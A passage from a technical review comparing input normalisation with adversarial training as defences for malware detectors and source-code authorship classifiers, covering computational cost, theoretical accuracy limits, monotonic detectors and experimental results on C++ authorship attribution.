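3. The maximum loss over $T(x)$ is 1 exactly if the system can reach a state with the property.

A perfect inner search would therefore solve every reachability problem, and reachability is PSPACE-hard. Suppose 20 simple machines, each with ten internal states, read the same text letter by letter, and we want to know whether some text puts them all into an accepting state. Recording the current state of every machine takes only 80 bits, but there are $10^{20}$ combinations, and the shortest route to an accepting combination may be extremely long. The extra difficulty comes from long chains of changes. If the attacker can make only a modest number of changes,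 a computer can quickly check any proposed chain, and the problem is in NP.

These results describe worst cases. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they chose networks to suit their proofs, without asking how likely such networks are in practice. They also tested ordinary attacks on small image classifiers with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. An exact solver found the nearest adversarial example to each image, and the best result from a pool of seven fast attacks was on average only 2 to 5 per cent further away. The exact solver took about 45,000 processor-core hours, while a faster version of the attack pool took about eight hours on one desktop computer. For pixels, then, approximate searches can come close to the optimum, at least on networks small enough to check, but there is no comparable evidence here for long chains of program changes.

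### The strongest adversarial example as a normal form

The argument in the 2020 preprint by Wang and colleagues that normalising is no harder than a perfect inner search applies to reversible changes and uses the strongest adversarial example as the normal form:

$$N(x) = \arg\max_{z:\, x \to_R^* z} \ell(f(z), y)$$

A deployed system cannot compute this, because it doesn't have the correct label $y$. The formula can also fail in training, where labels are available. If a file by Ana and a file by Boris belong to the same group, the version that looks least like Ana's work may not be the one that looks least like Boris's, so the group would have two normal forms. The normal forms also depend on the classifier $f$, which has to be trained on them.

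The argument works if the developer chooses one label and one already trained classifier in advance, and uses them to score every input. The highest-scoring version is then the same for the whole group, and the developer can find it without knowing the correct label. It is no longer the strongest attack on the deployed system, but a normal form doesn't have to be. Normalising is therefore no harder than a perfect inner search.

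Normalisation's guarantee assumes a perfect search, but real searches are approximate. This matters less for adversarial training, which can use any of the distant peaks that Mądry and colleagues found, since they all have similar loss. A normaliser that returned a different peak for each starting point would not make two versions of an input identical, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

Exact normalisation can also be as hard as reachability, the problem of deciding whether permitted changes lead from $x$ to $z$. If we add a permitted change from $z$ back to $x$, the two inputs belong to the same equivalence group if and only if the original changes lead from $x$ to $z$, so comparing their normal forms solves the reachability problem. The preprint gives a general normalising algorithm that always finishes, but it works on a graph with one node for every possible input, which would mean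 $2^{22761}$ nodes for the malware features.

Normalisation is cheap when the permitted changes have a simple structure, as with interchangeable calls, which the normaliser merges in one pass.

### Where the costs fall

Adversarial training adds its cost during training. Let $E$ be the number of epochs (passes through the training data), $s$ the number of search steps per input, and $b$ the time that one search step takes for the whole training set. For normalisation, let $c$ be the time to normalise one input, $m$ the number of training inputs and $q$ the number of inputs the system classifies once in use. If the developer normalises the training data once and stores the result, the extra costs compared with an undefended classifier are:

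| | Extra cost in training | Extra cost in use |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | $E s b$ | 0 |
| Input normalisation | $c m$ | $c q$ |

The totals are equal when

$$q = \frac{E s b}{c} - m$$

Below this number of queries normalisation is cheaper, and above it adversarial training is.

*Ignition Phase* (2025) provides figures for the training side. On one graphics card, an ordinary epoch took 19.25 seconds, and an epoch with 20 steps of projected gradient descent took 123.85 seconds. The search therefore added 104.6 seconds per epoch, or 10,460 seconds over 100 epochs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The paper doesn't involve a normaliser, so the times in the left column below are assumptions:

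| Time to normalise one input | Queries at which the costs are equal |
|---|---|
| 0.01 milliseconds | about 1.05 billion |
| 1 millisecond | 10.41 million |
| 10 milliseconds | 996,000 |
| 1 second | none |

If normalisation takes one second per input, normalising the training set alone takes 50,000 seconds, so adversarial training takes less time from the start. Normalisation is faster when the inner search is over programs, because that search is so slow. In the authorship experiments of Wang and colleagues, adversarial training took more than 20 days and normalisation added less than 12 hours.

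The formula simplifies by giving every second of computing the same weight. A delay on every query may bother users more than a long training run, and a normaliser may run on cheaper hardware than the search. Retraining also matters because, as McFadden and colleagues note, malware detectors get worse over time as both malware and harmless software change. A developer who retrains the detector every month has to repeat the search each time, but can reuse the stored normal forms of old files as long as the normalisation rules stay the same.

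Adversarial training also increases the computation needed for each query if it requires a larger classifier. Mądry and colleagues found that robust classification needs larger networks, and for CIFAR-10 they made the layers ten times wider.

There may be a theoretical reason to accept some extra work when a classifier is in use. Marro and Lombardi prove that finding parameters that make a classifier robust, even around a single input, belongs to a class of problems that researchers believe to be harder than NP. The developer needs parameters that withstand every alteration, while an attacker has to find only one that does damage. Their proposal, Counter-Attack, avoids this problem by running an attack on every input and flagging the input if the attack succeeds. If that attack is exact, no alteration within the chosen limit can change the label without raising a flag. The extra work is one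 search per query, plus dealing with the flagged inputs. Normalisation also moves part of the defence from training to use, though the proof doesn't cover it.

### Cheaper adversarial training

Recent work has greatly reduced the computation needed to search for pixel changes. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than 20 training methods, using the same network and settings for each dataset. The table shows four of them, with accuracy measured against AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. Tiny-ImageNet is a harder collection of small photographs.

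| Training method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 time | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, with averaged parameters | 50.49% | 7,027 s | 19.77% | 28,573 s |
| LIET (one search step) | 49.99% | 2,605 s | 19.88% | 11,463 s |
| FGSM-RS-CS (one search step) | 48.64% | 1,824 s | 18.74% | 10,000 s |
| FreeAT (reuses gradients) | 44.34% | 1,979 s | 13.51% | 8,293 s |

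LIET needed 37 per cent of the multi-step method's time on CIFAR-10 and lost half a percentage point of accuracy. Some one-step methods, however, can suddenly lose almost all their robustness during training. Even if all of LIET's 2,605 seconds counted as extra computing time, a normaliser that takes 10 milliseconds per input would use more time in total after roughly 210,000 queries.

Other methods run the search less often. *Ignition Phase* replaces the first 10 to 30 of 100 epochs with ordinary training, which saves 8 to 25 per cent of the time. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) attacks only selected inputs, such as those close to the boundary between two labels. On CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST, this cut the computation for the attacks by up to a factor of three and gave robustness comparable to full adversarial training.

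*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) describes a method that doesn't use the pixel gradient. An epoch on MNIST took 12.7 seconds, which is 8.7 times faster than with the usual 40 search steps, though one-step methods still need less computation. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes methods that reduce the memory needed for large models by training only a small set of added parameters.

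Much of this progress depends on inputs that can change by small amounts, such as pixels. A one-step gradient method cannot rewrite a C++ file. Attacking fewer files, or starting the attacks later in training, could also save time for programs, but each remaining attack would take as long as before.

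## When normalisation gives one label to inputs that need different ones

Normalisation can take much less compute than adversarial training, but it makes the classifier give every input in a merged group the same label. This can reduce accuracy even when the attacker's changes don't affect what a program does. Two programs that do the same thing should presumably get the same label, but a classifier sees only some features of a program, and a feature that has no effect on what the program does can still be a good clue to its label.

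### How a change that preserves meaning can alter the most likely label

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with zip tools and ransomware. Both read files and write them back in another form, so a detector that only looks at API calls may receive the same feature list $x$ for both. If most programs with this list are ransomware, the best label for $x$ is "malicious", and the detector will be wrong about the zip tools. The makers of zip tools could agree to add a secret pattern to their products, such as a call that serves no purpose. Nearly all programs with the new feature list $z$ would then be zip tools, so the best label for $z$ would be "harmless", even though the pattern doesn't change what any program does. The pattern stops working once a ransomware author discovers it and adds it too.

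Such clues can also arise without any agreement. In the 2022 paper, Wang and colleagues describe two API calls that do the same job, one open-source and the other secured by authentication. Most malware authors use the open-source call because it is more convenient, so its presence becomes a strong sign of malware. An attacker who gets past the authentication can switch to the secured call and look harmless.

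A defender who merges $x$ and $z$ discards information that helps classify ordinary inputs. The harm depends on whether the two inputs need different labels and whether the attacker can reverse the change.

### Three patterns of permitted change

If the attacker can turn $x$ into $z$ and both have the same most likely label, a classifier can be robust to that change without losing accuracy. For example, if Ana and Boris use for loops and while loops equally often, a normaliser that turns every for loop into a while loop removes nothing that would help tell them apart.

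Now suppose that the labels differ and the change is reversible. Let $x$ make up 0.6 of all inputs and always be malicious, let $z$ make up the other 0.4 and always be harmless, and let the attacker turn either into the other. The sensible ways to label them are:

| Label for $x$ | Label for $z$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| malicious | harmless | 1.00 | 0 |
| malicious | malicious | 0.60 | 0.60 |
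| harmless | harmless | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Merging $x$ and $z$ lowers the best clean accuracy from 1.00 to 0.60. It doesn't lower the best robust accuracy, because no classifier can exceed 0.60 there. If attackers alter a share $a$ of the inputs, chosen at random, the classifier with separate labels gets a share $1 - a$ of all inputs right, while the merged classifier gets 0.60 right whatever $a$ is. Merging is therefore better when attackers alter more than 40 per cent of the inputs.

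One-way changes can make merging much more harmful. Suppose the attacker can turn $x$ into $z_1$ or $z_2$ but can't go back, and that all three have different labels. According to Wang and colleagues, this often happens with code injection, where $x$ might be an abstract function and $z_1$ and $z_2$ two concrete versions of it with different purposes. In their numerical example, $x$ has probability 0.02, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ have probability 0.49 each:

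| Labelling | Clean accuracy | Robustness | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input gets its own label | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| All three get the label of $z_1$ | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

To be robust at $x$, a classifier has to give $z_1$ and $z_2$ the same label, which means getting one of them wrong. Because $x$ is rare, it is better to give up on $x$. If $x$ has the same correct label as $z_1$, merging all three gives 0.51 instead of 0.49, but giving $z_1$ and $z_2$ separate labels still gives 0.98.

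According to the 2020 preprint, adversarial training is the better choice for overall utility in this case. The training loss includes every input that the attacker can get mislabelled, so it is lower here for separate labels (0.02) than for a single label (0.51). With different probabilities, the single label can have the lower loss. If $x$ has probability 0.6 and the other two inputs have 0.2 each, separate labels give a robust accuracy of 0.4, and using the label of $x$ for all three gives 0.6. Adversarial training can find the better option in both cases if the inner search is good enough and the classifier is flexible enough.

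The example shows the harm of merging more clearly than the benefit of adversarial training, because with probabilities of 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49, ordinary training would also learn the three separate labels and reach 0.98.

### Each merger can only lower the best accuracy

In practice, the same feature list can belong to inputs with different labels, as with the zip tools and the ransomware. Let $\mu(x)$ be the probability that a random input is $x$, and let $\eta(x, l)$ be the probability that an input $x$ has label $l$. If a normaliser merges the inputs into groups $C_1, \dots, C_k$, the best accuracy that any classifier can reach is

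$$\mathrm{Acc}^* = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \max_{l} \sum_{x \in C_i} \mu(x)\, \eta(x, l)$$

The inner sum is the share of all inputs that are in group $C_i$ and have label $l$. The best classifier gives each group the label for which this share is largest. Suppose, for example, that half of all programs are zip tools or ransomware, in these proportions:

| | Ransomware | Zip tools | Correct with the best label |
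|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ (without the secret pattern) | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| $z$ (with the secret pattern) | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| $x$ and $z$ merged | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

Separate labels classify 0.46 of all programs correctly, and a shared label only 0.28.

The 2020 preprint merges two groups whenever a permitted change leads from a member of one to a member of the other, so adding a change to the attacker's list can merge two groups, $C$ and $D$. Let $C_l$ be the share of all inputs that are in $C$ and have label $l$, and define $D_l$ in the same way for $D$. Before the merger, the two groups contribute $\max_l C_l + \max_l D_l$ to the best possible accuracy. Afterwards they contribute $\max_l (C_l + D_l)$. This can't be larger, because for every label $l$, $C_l$ is at most the maximum for $C$ and $D_l$ is at most the maximum for $D$. The two totals are equal only if some label is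 the most common in both groups.

With two labels, the merged group gets whichever of the best labels for $C$ and $D$ has the larger lead, and the loss equals the smaller lead. In the table, ransomware leads by 0.24 in $x$ and zip tools lead by 0.18 in $z$, so the loss is 0.18. The loss from merging is therefore small if one of the groups is rare, or if its members are hard to classify anyway.

Researchers who build symmetry into neural networks face the same loss. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) gives the limit for groups whose members are all equally common. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, extended it to members with unequal probabilities, and *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) restates it. (Wang, Zhu and colleagues are a different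 team from the one that compared normalisation with adversarial training.)

A half turn changes a printed 6 into a 9, so a network that must give the same label to all eight versions of an image produced by quarter turns and reflections has to give both digits the same label. If a rotated 9 looked exactly like a 6 and all ten digits were equally common, the two would make up a fifth of the data and the shared label would be wrong for half of that fifth, limiting accuracy to 90 per cent. In a test, such a network reached 92.5 per cent, probably because the match isn't exact in some fonts. An ordinary network reached 96.62 per cent. Nearly all of the loss was on the two digits, with accuracy falling from 94.93 to 63.08 per cent on 6 and from 96.13 to 76.17 per cent on 9.

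On handwritten digits, the symmetric network was 96.15 per cent accurate and the ordinary one 98.21 per cent. The largest drop was on the digit 2, from 98.62 to 91.84 per cent, because a handwritten 2 can look like a 5 when flipped, a conflict that is easier to miss than the one between 6 and 9.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues also show that merging can do harm even if no two inputs in the data share a normal form. Take four points with three coordinates each:

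| Point | Label |
|---|---|
| $(0, 0, 1)$ | A |
| $(1, 1, 1)$ | A |
| $(0, 1, -1)$ | B |
| $(1, 0, -1)$ | B |

A linear model can separate the labels by the sign of the last coordinate. If a normaliser removes that sign, each point has the same normal form as its mirror image. None of the mirror images is in the data, so no two points with different labels get the same normal form. But the model can now use only the first two coordinates to tell the points apart, and no straight line puts $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ on one side and $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$ on the other. A linear model therefore gets at most three of the four right. In the earlier example with five features, merging interchangeable API calls made a simpler model sufficient, but here merging means that a linear model is no longer sufficient.

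### Merging only inputs that the attacker can turn into each other

The 2022 paper avoids the loss from one-way changes by merging only the members of an equivalence group, which the attacker can turn into one another. Wang and colleagues prove that this never lowers the best robust accuracy. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take a classifier $f$ with the highest possible robust accuracy, and suppose that it gives different labels to members of some equivalence group $E$.
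2. Pick one member of $E$ and give its label to the whole group. Leave all other labels as they are, and call the new classifier $f'$.
3. Take any input $w$. If the attacker can get from $w$ to one member of $E$, the attacker can get to all of them. The feasible set $T(w)$ therefore contains either all of $E$ or none of it.
4. If $T(w)$ contains none of $E$, then $f$ and $f'$ agree on the whole of $T(w)$, and nothing changes for $w$.
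5. If $T(w)$ contains all of $E$, then $f$ gave at least two different labels within $T(w)$. It was therefore not robustly accurate at $w$, and $f'$ can't do worse.

Repeating this for every group gives a classifier that assigns one label to each group and is at least as robustly accurate as $f$. All members of a group have the same normal form, so a classifier that takes only normal forms as input can do equally well.

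The theorem compares the best possible classifiers, which training may not find. Clean accuracy can also fall, as in the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. No defence can reach the best robust accuracy without that loss.

The two versions of the paper therefore describe different normalisers, which give different results for the inputs with probabilities 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49:

| | 2020 preprint | 2022 paper |
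|---|---|---|
| Inputs with the same normal form | All inputs that permitted changes connect, in either direction | Inputs that the attacker can turn into each other |
| Groups formed from $x$, $z_1$ and $z_2$ | One | Three |
| Best robust accuracy | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Guarantee | Covers every permitted change | Covers only changes within an equivalence group |

Complete robustness requires the 2020 rule. Suppose a classifier gives different labels to two inputs connected by a chain of permitted changes. Somewhere along the chain, two neighbouring inputs must have different labels, and the attacker can turn one into the other. A classifier that is robust at every input must therefore give all connected inputs the same label, whether or not it uses a normaliser.

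The malware experiments show how much accuracy normalisation can lose. The attacker there may add any API call to a program. Adding calls to a program that has none can produce every possible feature list, so additions connect all the lists to one another. The 2020 rule would therefore give every list the same normal form, and on a dataset that is half malware the detector would be right half the time. The 2022 rule wouldn't merge lists connected only by additions, because the attacker can't undo an addition. The normaliser would then leave every list unchanged and give no protection against added calls. Wang and colleagues avoid both outcomes by normalising only the interchangeable calls and using adversarial training against additions.

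### The best that any defence could do

Robust accuracy may be low because the defence is poor, or because the labels conflict so much that no defence could do better. A conflict graph can separate the two explanations. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) defines this graph for two classes. Each labelled example is a point in the graph, and a line joins two examples if they have different labels and their feasible sets overlap. The attacker can turn two joined examples into the same input, and any label the classifier gives that input is wrong for one of them.

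The examples that a classifier gets right under every attack can therefore have no lines between them. The reverse is also true. Given any set of examples without lines between them, a classifier can label the whole feasible set of each one correctly, because feasible sets in this collection only overlap if their labels agree. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, use this to extend the method to more than two classes. For classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input,

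$$\text{best robust accuracy} = \max_{S \text{ without conflicts}} \Pr[S]$$

where $S$ is a set of examples and $\Pr[S]$ is their total probability.

In the example with one-way changes, $x$ can become $z_1$ or $z_2$, but $z_1$ and $z_2$ cannot change. If all three have different labels, lines join $x$ to each of the others, but no line joins $z_1$ and $z_2$. The most probable set without conflicts is therefore $z_1$ and $z_2$, with a total probability of 0.98. If the attacker could also turn $z_1$ and $z_2$ back into $x$, every feasible set would contain all three inputs and lines would join every pair. Only one input could be safe, so the best robust accuracy would be 0.49, which a defence that merges all three could also reach.

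Fast algorithms can find the heaviest set for two classes, but the problem is NP-hard for three or more. With three or more classes, a classifier that sometimes answers at random may also do better than any with fixed answers. Suppose three equally common examples have different labels, and the attacker can turn any two of them into the same input, but not all three. A classifier with fixed answers can be right on only one example under attack, so its robust accuracy is at most one third. A classifier that picks at random between the two possible labels whenever it sees a shared input is right at least half the time on each example.

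Bhagoji and colleagues computed the lowest possible loss under attack for pairs of classes from standard image datasets, with 5,000 training images per class. They limited the attacker by the straight-line distance between the original and altered images (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes). The lowest possible loss was zero up to a distance of about 3 on the handwritten digits of MNIST and about 4 on CIFAR-10, because the attacker could not turn two images with different labels into the same image. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, a distance of 5 was enough to do this for some images. The lowest possible loss was then 0.401, and adversarial training reached 0.451 on the training data. Always giving both classes equal probability would result in a loss of 0.693.

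The gap between trained networks and the best possible classifier is much larger with more classes. Dai and colleagues used TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, to train a network to tell planes, birds and ships apart. The network's error rate did not fall much below 60 per cent, even on the training images, at a distance where the best possible classifier would make almost no errors. Larger networks helped only a little. With all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the best model with proven robustness on a public leaderboard had an error rate of 60 per cent at a distance of 1, where the lowest possible error rate is zero.

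These limits are optimistic because they apply to a fixed set of training images. A classifier that reaches them might do badly on new images, and Bhagoji and colleagues found that the lowest possible loss rises as they include more examples. Still, if a network fails on training images whose feasible sets don't overlap, those images don't conflict, so the errors must come from the model or the way it was trained.

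There is also a theoretical reason to expect few conflicts if the attacker can only make small changes. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, study two-class problems in which the attacker can move an input by at most $\epsilon$. They prove that the boundary of the best robust classifier is at most a distance of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ from the boundary of the most accurate classifier, or of order $\epsilon$ if the most accurate classifier's boundary is regular enough. The result assumes a classifier that can take any shape, and it doesn't help with chains of program changes, which have no small $\epsilon$.

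If a malware attacker can add unlimited API calls, they can turn any program into one that uses every call, so all feasible sets contain the same feature list. Every malicious example then conflicts with every harmless one. On a dataset that is half malware, no defence can exceed 50 per cent robust accuracy.

### Detectors whose score can only rise

This limit assumes that attackers alter harmless programs as well as malicious ones, but the makers of harmless software have no reason to get it flagged as malware. A detector therefore only has to keep flagging malware, whatever its author adds.

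Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, define robustness in this one-sided way. Let $s(P)$ be the score that a detector gives a program $P$, and let it flag any program with a score of at least $\tau$. The detector is robust if, whenever the attacker can turn $P$ into $P'$,

$$s(P) \ge \tau \implies s(P') \ge \tau$$

A *monotonic* detector's score never falls when a feature rises. If an attacker can only raise features, for example by adding calls, they cannot lower the score, so the detector is robust to these changes. This holds for any number of changes, and proving it doesn't require a search for adversarial examples.

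Such a detector doesn't have to give all connected inputs the same label. Suppose that $z_1$ is malicious, that $x$ and $z_2$ are harmless, and that adding calls can turn $x$ into $z_1$ or $z_2$. A monotonic detector can flag only $z_1$ and be right about all three. The 2020 normaliser would merge them and reach an accuracy of 0.51 at best. If $x$ is also malicious, its author can turn it into the harmless-looking $z_2$, so the detector must either miss $x$ or wrongly flag $z_2$. Missing $x$ lowers accuracy by only 0.02.

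Gimenez and colleagues also prove, conversely, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic detector applied to suitably processed features. The proof uses the robust detector's own scores to order the feature lists, so it shows that the right processing exists but not how to find it without already having a robust detector.

How features are processed matters when an attacker can swap one call for another. Suppose a monotonic detector counts how often a program uses CreateFile and CreateFileEx, and the attacker replaces one CreateFile call with CreateFileEx. The CreateFile count falls by one, which might lower the program's score. The sum of the two counts stays the same, so the detector can safely use the sum instead. Adding the counts merges the two calls in much the same way as the OR that Wang and colleagues use. Features that measure proportions also need care, because an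 attacker can lower the share of one kind of byte in a file by adding bytes of other kinds.

The paper's system, ERDALT, learns such sums from example attacks. Its first layer combines the features linearly, and training penalises the layer if any example attack lowers one of the combined values. A monotonic network then calculates the score. The trained detector is provably robust if a single change can affect the features in only finitely many ways and the developer knows them all during training. With a limited sample of attacks, it has no such guarantee.

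Gimenez and colleagues ran eight attacks on 200 malware samples that each detector had correctly flagged. The table gives the share that stayed flagged under all eight. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random piece of malware higher than a random harmless program, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Boosted trees add up the results of many small decision trees. All the detectors in the table started from EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features.

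| Detector | AUC | Samples that stayed flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no defence | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Boosted trees, without features that example attacks lowered | 93.8% | 100% |
| Monotonic boosted trees, without those features | 86.7% | 100% |
| ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Boosted trees with adversarial training | 97.6% | about 95% |

Making the trees monotonic didn't help while the attacker could still lower some of the features. Once the researchers removed those features, no attack succeeded against either monotonic or ordinary trees, and the ordinary trees had a higher AUC. Adversarial training kept the full AUC, but about one attack in twenty succeeded.

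The researchers also chose 40 features by hand that an attacker without the malware's source code can't easily lower. If that assumption holds, monotonic trees are provably robust on these features, and no attack in the tests evaded them. Ordinary trees on the same features have no such proof, but they still flagged 99 per cent of the samples under attack. Their AUC was 92.3 per cent, compared with 76.2 per cent for the monotonic trees, so gaining the proof meant losing about 16 points of AUC.

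## A direct comparison on source-code authorship

Wang and colleagues measured what each defence loses on a real task, where a classifier names the programmer who wrote a C++ file. Investigators could use such a classifier to trace malware or settle plagiarism cases. A programmer who wants to stay anonymous or frame somebody else has a reason to fool it.

### The files and the attack

*Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (Quiring, Maier and Rieck, 2019) is the source of both the files and the attack. The 1,632 files are solutions by 204 programmers to the same eight challenges from the 2017 Google Code Jam competition. Because everyone solved the same problems, a classifier can't recognise authors by what their programs do. In each of eight test rounds, the classifier is trained on seven challenges (1,428 files) and tested on the one held back (204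 files).

Because layout is easy to forge, Quiring and colleagues also ran every file through a code formatter, which gives all files the same indentation and spacing. Even the "undefended" classifiers in the comparison therefore work on already partly normalised code.

One of the two classifiers is a random forest that uses both the words and the syntax of a program. The other is an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, that uses only the words. Without an attack, the random forest attributes 90.4 per cent of the files to the right author, and the LSTM 88.4 per cent.

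The attacker has 42 kinds of change, which affect loops, variable types, input and output commands, function boundaries and names. A single change often leaves the classifier's scores as they were, so an attacker who only kept changes that helped immediately would soon get stuck. This is why Quiring and colleagues use the Monte Carlo tree search mentioned earlier, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo. Each node of the tree is a version of the file, and each branch is one change. The search repeats four steps:

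1. Pick a version that has led to good results or that the search has hardly explored.
2. From there, try several random sequences of changes (play-outs), and ask the classifier to score each resulting file.
3. Add the new versions to the tree.
4. Pass the scores back up the tree, so that every earlier version has a record of where it led.

After a set number of repeats, the search moves to the first change with the best average score and starts again from there. It stops when the classifier attributes the file to the wrong author, or when it runs out of attempts or stops making progress. It needs only the classifier's scores, so it works on a random forest as well as a neural network. Against the undefended classifiers, it succeeded on 99 per cent of the files they had attributed correctly. Most of these attacks affected fewer than five lines, in files averaging 74 lines.

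### Accuracy and running time

Wang and colleagues' normaliser is the score-lowering one described earlier, and it covers 35 of the 42 changes. They tested it in three settings. In the first, a non-adaptive attacker uses the 35 covered changes without knowing about the normaliser. In the second, an adaptive attacker uses the same changes but plans with the normalised file's scores. In the third, the adaptive attacker may use all 42 changes. The table gives the percentage of files attributed correctly, with the standard deviation over the eight rounds.

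| Classifier | No attack | Non-adaptive, 35 changes | Adaptive, 35 changes | Adaptive, 42 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, undefended | 88.4 ± 3.7 | 21.1 ± 2.8 | 21.1 ± 2.8 | 0.9 ± 0.4 |
| LSTM, adversarially trained | 76.7 ± 3.8 | 30.8 ± 4.0 | 30.8 ± 4.0 | 25.2 ± 5.1 |
| LSTM, normalised | 78.7 ± 4.8 | 73.7 ± 3.6 | 71.2 ± 4.8 | 49.9 ± 7.4 |
| Random forest, undefended | 90.4 ± 1.7 | 13.2 ± 3.3 | 13.2 ± 3.3 | 1.0 ± 0.4 |
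| Random forest, normalised | 76.1 ± 3.8 | 72.3 ± 4.0 | 70.5 ± 4.6 | 37.3 ± 13.3 |

(The two settings with 35 changes are the same attack if there is no normaliser to adapt to.)

On unaltered files, the two defended LSTMs are about equally accurate, since the two-point difference is smaller than the spread between rounds. Under the adaptive attack, normalisation leads by 40 points, far more than the spread. Its lead shrinks to 25 points once the attacker can use the seven changes the normaliser doesn't cover.

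The table has no adversarially trained random forest because standard adversarial training adjusts a model step by step along a gradient, which a forest doesn't have. Normalisation worked with the forest's existing training procedure, but it reduced the forest's clean accuracy more than the LSTM's (14.3 points against 9.7), probably because the forest also relies on syntax, and much of what the normaliser makes uniform is syntax.

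It is uncertain which attack produced the normalised classifiers' results in the last column. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2020), a preprint on the same experiment, reports the same 49.9 and 37.3 per cent for a different attack, which starts from the normal form and uses only the seven uncovered changes. The published paper says that its 42-change attack mostly uses those seven, but results from two different attacks are very unlikely to match to the decimal place on both classifiers. On either reading, the uncovered changes cause most of the damage.

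The preprint also reports an attack that uses all 42 changes but isn't adapted to the normaliser. The normalised LSTM kept 71.5 per cent accuracy against it, over 20 points more than against the attacker who knows about the normaliser. A test without an adaptive attack would have missed most of the remaining weakness.

The preprint also measures how far the attack still shifts a file's features after normalisation. In the undefended LSTM, the 42-change attack shifted them by an average of 61.4 per cent of their original size, measured as straight-line distance. With normalisation, the shift was 14.3 per cent. For the forest, it fell from 21.4 to 6.8 per cent.

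Normalising the dataset and ordinary training each took less than 12 hours on a server with 72 processor cores, while adversarial training took more than 20 days. At 12 hours for 1,632 files, normalisation takes about 26 seconds per file. With these figures, the formula from the section on costs gives a break-even point of about 64,000 queries. The true number is higher, because 12 hours is an upper limit and 20 days a lower one. Few authorship investigations are likely to involve that many files.

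### Was adversarial training given a fair chance?

The adversarial training in this experiment was a reduced version. The full search takes minutes per file, and ten passes through the training files in each of the eight rounds require about 114,000 attacked files. Wang and colleagues therefore made several cuts:

- They started from the finished undefended LSTM and fine-tuned it, instead of training from scratch.
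- They attacked all the training files together at the start of each epoch, so that the processor cores could work in parallel. By the end of the epoch, the model had changed and the attacks were out of date.
- They reduced the maximum depth of the search from 25 to 5.
- They reduced the number of random play-outs at each node from 50 to 10.

After ten epochs, the model classified about 60 per cent of files correctly against this weaker search, but only 30.8 per cent against the full one. Much of the resistance it learned in training didn't carry over to a longer search with the same kinds of change. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI models for code, calls adversarial training on rewritten programs the main defence against such rewriting, but warns more generally that it can fail against new attacks and make models worse on ordinary code.

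The experiment therefore shows that normalisation is much the better choice for a defender with about 20 days on a server of this size. Nobody tested adversarial training with the full search, and the 60 per cent result doesn't predict how well it would do. A stronger attack in training makes the task harder for the model but also lets it learn more, and a larger network or more epochs might help too. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of play-outs, restoring all 50 would take more than 100 days. If it also grows in proportion to depth, the full search would take more than 500 days.

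The comparison also depends on which code changes the normaliser covers. It leaves out inlining (copying a function's commands into the place that calls it) because inlining can break other files. That is a good reason in a large software project, but contest entries are single files, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that inlining may be possible there. Covering it might have improved the normaliser's results on this dataset.

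Renaming is the more important omission. In Quiring and colleagues' attempts to imitate a particular programmer, the family of changes that includes renaming accounted for 38 per cent of the changes used against the forest and 48 per cent of those used against the LSTM, more than any other family. Wang and colleagues leave it out because of the risk of hiding the real author and because an attacker may know the imitated programmer's habits better than the defender does. But if attackers can rename freely, renaming is reversible, and by the theorem in the previous section, normalising names would not lower the best possible robust accuracy. It would probably lower clean accuracy, since names are a useful clue in unaltered files.

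All the accuracies under attack were measured against particular attacks, so a better search could lower them. The tree search uses only the classifier's scores. An attacker who read the classifier's parameters, as Wang and colleagues' threat model allows, might lower accuracy further.

### When the lost accuracy is worth it

Every defence in the table lowers accuracy on unaltered files, so whether it pays depends on how many files have been altered. Let $a$ again be the share of inputs that attackers alter. Let $C_0$ and $C_1$ be the clean accuracy without and with the defence, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ the corresponding accuracy under attack. The overall accuracy is $(1-a)C_0 + aA_0$ without the defence and $(1-a)C_1 + aA_1$ with it. The defence is better if

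$$a\,(A_1 - A_0) > (1-a)(C_0 - C_1)$$

which means that $a$ has to exceed

$$a^* = \frac{C_0 - C_1}{(C_0 - C_1) + (A_1 - A_0)}$$

The threshold is the clean loss divided by the sum of the clean loss and the gain under attack. For the normalised LSTM under the adaptive attack, this is $9.7 / (9.7 + 50.1)$, or about 16 per cent.

| Defence | Clean loss (points) | Gain, 35 changes | Threshold | Gain, 42 changes | Threshold |
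|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, normalised | 9.7 | 50.1 | 16.2% | 49.0 | 16.5% |
| LSTM, adversarially trained | 11.7 | 9.7 | 54.7% | 24.3 | 32.5% |
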